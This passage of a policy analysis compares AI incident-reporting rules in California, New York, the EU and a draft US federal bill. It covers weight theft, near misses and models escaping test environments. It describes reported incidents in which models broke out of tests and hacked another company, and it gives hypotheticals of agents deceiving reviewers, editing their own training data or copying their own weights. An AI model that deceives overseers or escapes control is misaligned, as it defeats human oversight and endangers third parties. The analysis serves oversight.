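| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | No change | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | If it causes death or injury |
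| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | No change | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New dangerous capability | Not covered | First time a model reaches a threshold in the developer's own protocol | Not covered |
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |

The July bill already lacked a clause on failed controls, so a developer would not have had to report a forgotten internet connection in a test environment. But it did cover two important kinds of control failure. A developer would have had to report a theft of weights or deception by a model, regardless of the consequences.

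The committee's amendment would have gone further by requiring a developer to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed a capability threshold set in the developer's own safety documents, even if nothing had gone wrong. An example of such a threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The committee quoted recent Google and OpenAI documents that described models as close to a capability threshold. It also quoted the Working Group's observation that monitoring in other fields yields reports of "equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards".

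By September this fifth item had been removed and the harm conditions added. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen changes and gives one reason for them, "to address opposition concerns". One of the changes limits certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The analysis doesn't explain why developers should not have to tell the state about a theft of weights that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

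The opponents' objections partly explain the changes. In the July analysis, a coalition led by CalChamber called the definitions "vague and contradictory" and asked the legislature to "eliminate vague triggers". It pointed out that a developer cannot report incidents in systems that other companies have built on its model and that it does not control. It also objected that a catastrophe could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and the enacted text keeps only the single incident. The coalition objected to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack" because ordinary software can do that too. The final version covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

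Those changes answer the complaints, but the harm condition on stolen weights does not seem to. "Unauthorized access to the weights" was among the clearest triggers in the bill, since a developer can usually tell from its logs whether somebody got in. Adding "results in death or bodily injury" makes the trigger narrower and harder to apply, because the developer must now trace what a thief did with the copy.

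In September the coalition still opposed the amended bill unless the legislature changed it further. It criticised the rigid 15-day deadline and a $1 million penalty for what might be a "paperwork error". It wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that its requirements would formalise practices many frontier companies already followed.

The two analyses and the Act's findings still reflect parts of the earlier design. Both analyses say incident reporting is meant to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The findings say timely reports help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. This fits the deleted fifth item better than it fits anything in the enacted definition.

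Both analyses also give the example of a developer detecting that its model helped to develop a bioweapon, an incident so urgent that the developer should alert law enforcement at once. Yet the 24-hour duty applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If nobody has released the weapon, no harm has occurred, and the incident does not meet the second item. On a literal reading, the developer in the committee's own example has no duty to warn anyone. The committee's July amendments, which introduced the 24-hour duty, might have covered the case through the fifth item if the model had just reached a dangerous-capability threshold for the first time.

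### Arguments over the narrow trigger

Supporters of narrow triggers can argue that a law that carries a penalty should make clear in advance what companies must report, and companies know what a death is. The July wording was not entirely clear. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee who opens a folder of weights without the right permission and closes it again, and a state office with a small staff might have received many such reports. Each report would also have described a weakness at a company that foreign intelligence services want to steal from. The trade groups made a similar point about other filings under the Act, warning that the Office of Emergency Services would have to guard them against criminals and foreign adversaries.

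*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises the Act for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" and for following existing national and international standards. This is a good argument against telling developers how to build models, but a weaker one against requiring them to report, because reports of near misses are one way to demonstrate hypothetical risks.

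The other attraction is consistency between states. Because New York and Illinois adopted California's wording, a developer can train its staff once, on a single definition. But this benefit comes from sharing a definition, and the three states could share a broad one just as easily.

The case against starts from the Act's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead author Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, explains SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early and may act too late if they wait. The Act is supposed to generate evidence in the meantime. The report's examples of risks that have recently become real include models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Unless somebody was injured, a developer would have to report such an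 event only if it also met all six elements of the deception item. The Act may therefore collect little evidence of the incidents its supporters cite to show that evidence is needed. The report concludes that California will need to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported".

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the Act holds large developers to their published safety frameworks but gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This makes the narrow trigger a more serious problem, because a developer that fails to operate a control described in its framework may be breaking the law but has no duty to tell anyone. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill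 "does a little, not enough". By November 2026 he was recommending wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Supporters of the narrow definition have the stronger argument about trivial slips, but they have no good answer on stolen weights. The July wording on theft was clear, and if limited to actual copying, it would seldom have applied to anything trivial. It would also have produced a report while the police could still act on it.

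### The reporting duties compared

California and New York share a definition but differ in how quickly a developer must report and to whom.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to public safety authorities |
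| Clock starts | When the developer "discovers" the incident | When it determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same four items |
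| Public access to reports | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt from the public-records law |
| Yearly publication | Anonymised, aggregated report, from January 2027 | Public report with a summary of incidents and any recommended changes to the Act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements, adds independent audits of safety compliance, and takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Law firms' summaries disagree about the Illinois dates, so a developer should rely on the statute's own effective-date provisions.

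A company that operates in both California and New York will usually report to both within New York's 72-hour deadline, since it gains little by waiting until the fifteenth day to tell California what it has already told New York. The trade groups' worry that nobody knows all the facts by the deadline applies more strongly to New York. California's Act partly addresses this worry by letting developers amend their reports.

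When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written for companies' general counsel, advises them to define "discover" and other undefined terms. The advice is sensible, and it means that each developer partly sets its own deadline. One company may treat an incident as discovered when an engineer sees the alert, and another when a committee has confirmed the cause. New York's "reasonable belief" test gives developers less room to choose the starting point.

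Penalties are small relative to revenues of more than $500 million. The July amendments to SB 53 would have set penalties from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with 30 days to fix it, up to $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. The enacted version caps penalties at $1 million and scales them to the severity of the violation. In New York, a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would impose fines of $1 million and $3 million per day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

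### Periodic summaries of internal risk

Large developers must also report to the state even when no incident has occurred. In California, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing.

These summaries could reveal weak controls that incident reports would not. An honest assessment of the risk that a model circumvents oversight has to discuss the safeguards: whether reviewers can keep up with the code that agents write, how often a test environment turns out to have an open connection, and which systems an agent could reach with its permissions. Four connections left open by mistake in one quarter would not count as a critical safety incident, but the assessment should include them.

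The Act requires a summary but doesn't prescribe its contents, so how much the state learns depends on the developer. A company could write that it assessed the risk of circumvention and considers it low. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But a short summary can leave out a great deal without being false.

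The July bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The September version required confidential summaries instead. The trade groups still considered a quarterly schedule unnecessary. They also feared leaks, which is reasonable because a document that lists weak safeguards is useful to a thief. Confidentiality may also encourage developers to be frank.

But California does less with the summaries than it could. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but the Act doesn't require it to review the summaries. The Act expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but that provision omits the summaries. The yearly public report covers only incidents. A pattern of weak controls across several companies could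 therefore sit in the office's files without reaching lawmakers.

New York goes further here. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT may send the quarterly assessments to other government authorities, and that its annual public report will include observations about the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could therefore describe a common weakness even in a year with no critical safety incidents.

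### Putting the laws into practice

New York's Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on the statute that sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries and directs large developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. They must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay assessments, the fees that fund the oversight. The online portal opened on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. In The Paypers' report on the portal, a spokesperson would not say how the state would proceed against a company that failed to register.

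DIGIT is new. In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, with more staff to follow. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' safety frameworks. Deciding how to read "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" will be harder for the office than handling deadlines and registration. Developers would benefit from knowing its interpretation before an incident, since they have only 72 hours to file.

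When Mondaq described the Act in early 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime. It later opened its confidential portal. The office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal rule need not require reports to California, so a single national standard could leave the state without direct reports of incidents.

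The office must produce a yearly report from January 2027. The report must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If one company lost control of a model and somebody was hurt, most readers would know which company it was. The office may have to either identify a developer or give the legislature very little information.

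Ziosi and her co-writers count the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape for years how California handles these risks. One co-writer, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the Working Group, has joined Anthropic.

The states will also need a way to compare the reports they receive. A developer may report an incident to New York on the third day and send California a fuller account on the fifteenth, and neither state will automatically see the other's report. California's Act lets officials send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial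 regulators. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of a financial regulator.

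## The European Union's rules on serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, like the American state laws, requires developers to report events that have done harm. A voluntary code that most leading developers have signed also makes the theft of a model's weights reportable within five days, whether or not the theft has hurt anyone.

### The duty in Article 55

The duty falls on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose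 AI obligations under the AI Act*, the threshold is under review. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain.

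Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) concerns only these systems, and the draft itself (European Commission, 2025) expressly excludes incidents under Article 55. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Once both duties apply, a death caused by a high-risk system that one company built on another developer's model could trigger both.

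### What counts as a serious incident

European Commission's *Article 3* counts an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" as serious if it causes one of four results, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

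Each of these results is a harm, and the definition does not cover incidents that only create a risk of harm. If a developer leaves its biological-weapons filter off for nine hours and nobody asks a dangerous question, the Act does not require the developer to report it.

The list is still much wider than California's. Suppose an escaped model destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone. California's definition can miss this case. Under the Act, it is probably serious harm to property, although a developer might dispute whether data is property. The item on fundamental rights has no minimum, so a faulty system that publishes even one patient's medical records in breach of data-protection law may qualify.

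The definition fits the theft of model weights poorly. It concerns an AI *system*, meaning a model plus the software that lets it receive inputs and produce results. When a thief copies the weights, no system has malfunctioned, and the copying does not necessarily cause any of the four harms.

### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Independent experts wrote the Code, and Article 55 lets providers rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" and sets a deadline for the initial report that depends on what happened.

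| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report | A listed harm in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health (mental or physical), property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

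A cybersecurity breach can count as a serious incident without causing harm. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is the minimum that a term covers, so a developer cannot argue that a particular theft of weights was too minor to be a serious breach.

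A developer that has signed the Code must report a theft of weights within five days of discovering it, whereas California requires a report only once the theft has led to an injury.

The Code also treats deception differently from California's law. A coding agent that tricks a reviewer and so gains the power to edit its own training data may have committed a reportable breach under the Code if training data counts as an "associated asset", a phrase the Code does not define. The answer would be the same if the agent had got past the review without deceiving anyone, but California's item on deception would then probably not apply.

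The rules are so broad that an employee who merely opens a folder of weights without permission might trigger a report, as under California's July 2025 wording. The Code says only that the level of detail in a report should match the severity of the incident.

A developer could also argue that a cybersecurity breach is not in itself a serious incident, because the glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches. The five-day deadline would then apply only to a breach that had also caused one of the four harms, and would shorten the usual 15 days. That reading is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of the deadlines, which lists a breach alongside death and property damage as a result that calls for a report. The weights may also be worth billions, in which case their theft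 is arguably serious harm to property.

### Linking the model to the event

A developer must report an event only if its model's involvement led to the event, directly or indirectly, or if it suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood". Suppose a criminal gets a model to write malicious code and sells the code to someone who uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The model's involvement is indirect but still meets this causal requirement.

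The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. If the attack on the hospital happens in March and the police trace the code to the model in June, the period starts in June. When the incident is a theft of weights, the developer learns of its model's involvement as soon as it learns of the theft. "Involvement" is an odd word for a model that somebody only copied, but the glossary's reference to an unauthorised actor shows that the drafters meant to include human thieves.

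The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report them. This partly avoids a weakness of the American laws, under which a developer that does little monitoring will find few incidents to report. It helps less with failures inside the company, such as an agent quietly copying files, because outside sources are unlikely to mention them.

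### What the reports contain

The initial report covers seven points:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and the people it affected;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's involvement;
- what the developer has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The developer gives this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet have. Until the incident is resolved, it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the remaining risk.

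The final report must add a root cause analysis, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The initial report need not contain this analysis, although an honest account of the chain of events will often mention the safeguard that failed. "Mitigations" covers safety, security and governance measures, so it includes administrative controls as well as technical ones. If a thief reached the weights because one employee had lent another her security key, the developer should disclose that in the final report, but could omit it from California's "short and plain statement".

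The wording has two weaknesses. It ties the failed mitigations to the factors that produced "the model's outputs", which fits a chatbot that gave dangerous instructions better than a burglary in which the model produced no output. And "failures or circumventions" may not cover a safeguard that never existed, although anyone doing a competent root cause analysis would have to mention that it was missing.

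The schedule also allows the most useful information to arrive late. If a developer needs six months to resolve an incident, the full root cause analysis may not reach the AI Office for eight months. The four-weekly reports should include parts of the analysis as they become available, but the developer decides how far its investigation has progressed.

The European Commission published a standard template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, which connects it to Article 55 and Commitment 9. The Commission wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). It had issued a separate draft template for high-risk systems in September.

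The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with data breach notification under EU privacy law, which does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable because the office that receives the reports can also fine the company. The Code also makes it harder to avoid trouble by keeping poor records. Signatories must set up processes in advance to preserve evidence of incidents, because it is often scattered or overwritten before anyone notices, and they must keep what they gather for at least five years.

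### Companies outside the Code, and near misses

By July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta had not signed any of it.

Article 55 still binds a company that does not sign the Code, and the company must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. It must report "without undue delay" rather than within five days, and it can rely on the Act's narrower definition of a serious incident. If a thief copied the weights of a Meta model and nobody had yet used the copy, Meta would have a fair argument that it owed the AI Office no report. Even for companies that sign, the Code says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of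 compliance. Companies also have a transitional period to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Even signatories do not generally have to report near misses. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". An example is an engineer leaving a test environment connected to the internet for a weekend, without the model using the connection.

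The Code also requires developers to take near misses into account when they identify a model's risks. If a near miss probably indicates that those risks are unacceptable, the developer must reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages them, and look for cases where staff did not follow it. The developer then sends any updated framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with a note of what changed and why. Developers may also have to include data on near misses in the final report on a later incident, if the two seem connected.

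The AI Office could therefore learn of the forgotten connection from the explanation of a new rule, or as background to a real escape a year later. Usually it would not learn of it at all. This spares the office many small reports, but it also means the office cannot notice when five developers make the same mistake in the same month.

### Models that escape before release

Developers test a model extensively before they release it, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in these tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) similarly exempts research, testing and development, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it, even free of charge, for distribution or use in the EU in the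 course of a commercial activity.

On the narrow reading, these provisions leave an unreleased model outside Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from the definitions that duties such as incident reporting apply only once a model has been placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* likewise says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, a developer whose unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked another company would owe no report under Article 55, however much damage the model did. The exemption sensibly spares laboratories from completing market paperwork for every failed experiment, but the Huxiu commentary still considers it a structural gap in a law written for finished models.

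The Act supports the broad reading as well. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", and *Recital 115* says the duty to report arises if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). These passages show that the legislators were thinking about development, but do not quite show that the duty covers a model that never reaches the market, because "development" could mean only the development of models that later reach it.

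A better argument is that a company can place a model on the market by using it itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act's recitals exempt some purely internal uses, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

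This argument works well for an unreleased model that writes code for the developer's commercial products, but less well for one that has only been tested. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, had already set out four ways to bring internal use within the Act, and gave particular attention to the scientific research exception as an objection.

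Others argue that a model loses the exemption when it escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment and operates in the real world. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, which seems to support his argument, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. A developer would answer that an accidental escape does not meet that definition. Uuk's position therefore depends more on the Act's purpose than on its wording.

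The developer's position is weaker if the escaped model is a version of one it already sells. The Code generally treats the versions of a model together, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards. Companies often test this version to learn what the model can do without safeguards. It is hard to argue that the model is not yet on the market if customers are already using it with safeguards on.

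The exemption, read literally, favours the developer when a wholly new model escapes from a pure test, but the broad reading is stronger in most other cases. The narrow reading also faces a serious practical objection, because an unreleased model can do the same damage as a released one and may have fewer safeguards.

The Commission has not chosen between the readings. It told MLex in September 2026 that internal use, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He said legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover models that break out of their tests.

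The uncertainty matters most to a developer with five days to decide whether to report. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the July breach of Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. It can act through the AI Office to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective measures and impose fines. Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is €600 million, several hundred times the highest penalty in California.

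Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the office can impose fines at most and cannot restrict a model from the European market. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the enforcement measures available from August 2026, which contradicts his claim about restriction. His other point, that a restriction achieves little if people can still get the model on the internet, is harder to answer.

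Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. At the end of August, the Commission confirmed that it had used its new powers for the first time, to request information from more than 30 companies. It was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

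In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had not named the companies, and a request for information does not imply that a company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle. Her remark is closer to the broad reading, but it is a political statement and does not interpret the exemption. A few days later Euronews ran the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

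## Leaked, stolen and wrongly accessed models

A thief may copy a model's weights, an employee may publish them by mistake, or a stranger may use the model through someone else's account without obtaining the weights. The developer's duty to report depends mostly on whether anyone accessed the weights and, in the American states, on whether anyone was hurt.

### Six ways to lose the weights

SB 1047 listed six events that a developer had to report if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), they are "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. New York's first RAISE Act used the same words. Neither text defines them, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear:

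- Theft means taking a copy without any right to it. A hacker breaks into the developer's servers and downloads the weights.
- Misappropriation means abusing something that the owner has entrusted to you. A cloud company that hosts the weights uses them to build its own product.
- Malicious use means running the weights to do harm. A customer with a licensed copy makes it write malware.
- Inadvertent release means publishing by mistake. An engineer uploads the weights to a public website when she meant to upload a smaller model.
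- Unauthorised access means reaching the weights without permission, with or without copying them. A contractor opens the storage folder with a colleague's password and looks around.
- Escape means that the weights get out without a person taking them. A coding agent copies its own weights to a rented server.

Because the terms overlap, the state need not prove whether a missing copy was stolen or misappropriated. "Escape" has a narrower meaning in the bills than in the news, because it must be an escape "of the model weights". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the internet and then another company's systems, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Unless the weights also left, that incident does not count as an escape, though the bills' separate item on autonomous behaviour could cover it.

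### The clauses compared

Current state laws use three terms instead of six: unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration. Each counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

| | Events covered | Further condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and first RAISE Act | The six above | Increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| Present state laws | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
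| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | The breach must be serious | 5 days |
| Draft federal bill | Unauthorised access, theft, credible attempted theft, signs of compromise, a model's own attempt to move its weights | None | 7 days |

The last row describes the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June 2026.

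Even without the harm condition, the present state laws would cover fewer leaks than the older texts. If an engineer publishes the weights by mistake, nobody has exfiltrated them in the usual sense, and the people who download them from a public page have not bypassed any security. The term "modification" does add coverage of sabotage. For example, an intruder could alter the weights so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase, without stealing or releasing anything.

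The harm condition makes the larger difference. When the RAISE Act passed the New York Senate in 2025, its sponsor's office explained it using the example of a dangerous model "stolen by a malicious actor" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). Under the amended Act, a developer has to report such a theft only if it leads to an injury or a catastrophe.

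### LLaMA, Mistral and OpenAI's messages

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown requests to websites but could not retrieve the copies already downloaded. If an approved researcher leaked the weights, "misappropriation" fits best of the six terms, because that person was allowed to hold them but not to share them.

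None of today's laws would have applied to LLaMA, because training it took too little computation. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of the American threshold and about 5% of the European one.

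In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older Mistral model. This was also misappropriation by someone with lawful access, of a model far below the thresholds.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that someone had rounded its weights to save space. A developer might argue that a rounded copy no longer contains "the" weights of the model. SB 1047 would have ruled out this argument, because it covered copies with modifications other than fine-tuning. The federal draft rules it out more directly by defining weights as anything sufficient to substantially reproduce the model. California's Act has no equivalent wording, though a court would probably look at whether the copy works.

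In the third case, early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. No one has reported that weights were taken, and The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that no customer data had been taken and that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

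If the same three events happened today to models above the thresholds, California would not require a report for any of them, because nobody was injured. Under the EU Code, a leak like LLaMA's or Mistral's would probably be a serious breach, although a developer could argue that a licensed customer is not an "unauthorised actor" and that the customer's computer is not the model's secure storage. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have covered both leaks if the models were dangerous enough.

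The messaging intrusion is harder to classify. It falls outside the six terms because messages are not weights. It might be a "critical failure" of a technical control, but the state would have to show that the stolen discussions increased the risk of critical harm, for example because they described how OpenAI protects its weights. The European Commission has a better argument because the Code refers to cyberattacks, but it would depend on whether the breach was "serious". The federal draft would not clearly cover the intrusion. OpenAI may have had sound reasons for staying silent, but it was judging its own incident, and nobody outside the company could check its view of who the hacker was.

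### Using a model without copying it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies because the model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relies on one unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg saw. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

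One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined that member's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* puts more emphasis on the contractor's credentials. A control failed in either case. A system that checks who is asking and what that person may use should keep out unauthorized users even if they guess its address.

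The group used Mythos, but nobody has reported that it obtained a copy of the weights. The case therefore falls outside the access clauses of California's Act, SB 1047 and the federal draft. SB 1047 covered unauthorised *use* only if it caused or materially enabled critical harm, and the group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks.

New York's first RAISE Act comes closest to covering this case because it listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" without requiring harm. The state would still have needed demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. It could have argued that strangers had a powerful hacking tool and that only their own choice kept them from misusing it. Anthropic could have answered that a few hobbyists building simple things are evidence only of curiosity. The state's argument is stronger, because the next group to find the same gap might intend harm.

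The federal draft's near-miss clause seems written for such cases. It covers harm that a developer avoided only by luck, including "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". But the harm must also have been "reasonably likely to occur", which is hard to show when the people involved apparently never attempted an attack.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have breached the model. His first point is a good objection to a broad reporting duty. If people share passwords to every popular model, a law that covers all unauthorised use will produce a huge number of reports. A legislature could avoid this by covering only models that the developer has restricted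 because they are dangerous.

### Copying abilities through questions

A rival can also copy some of a model's capabilities without access to its weights, by sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely use it on their own models, but many forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.
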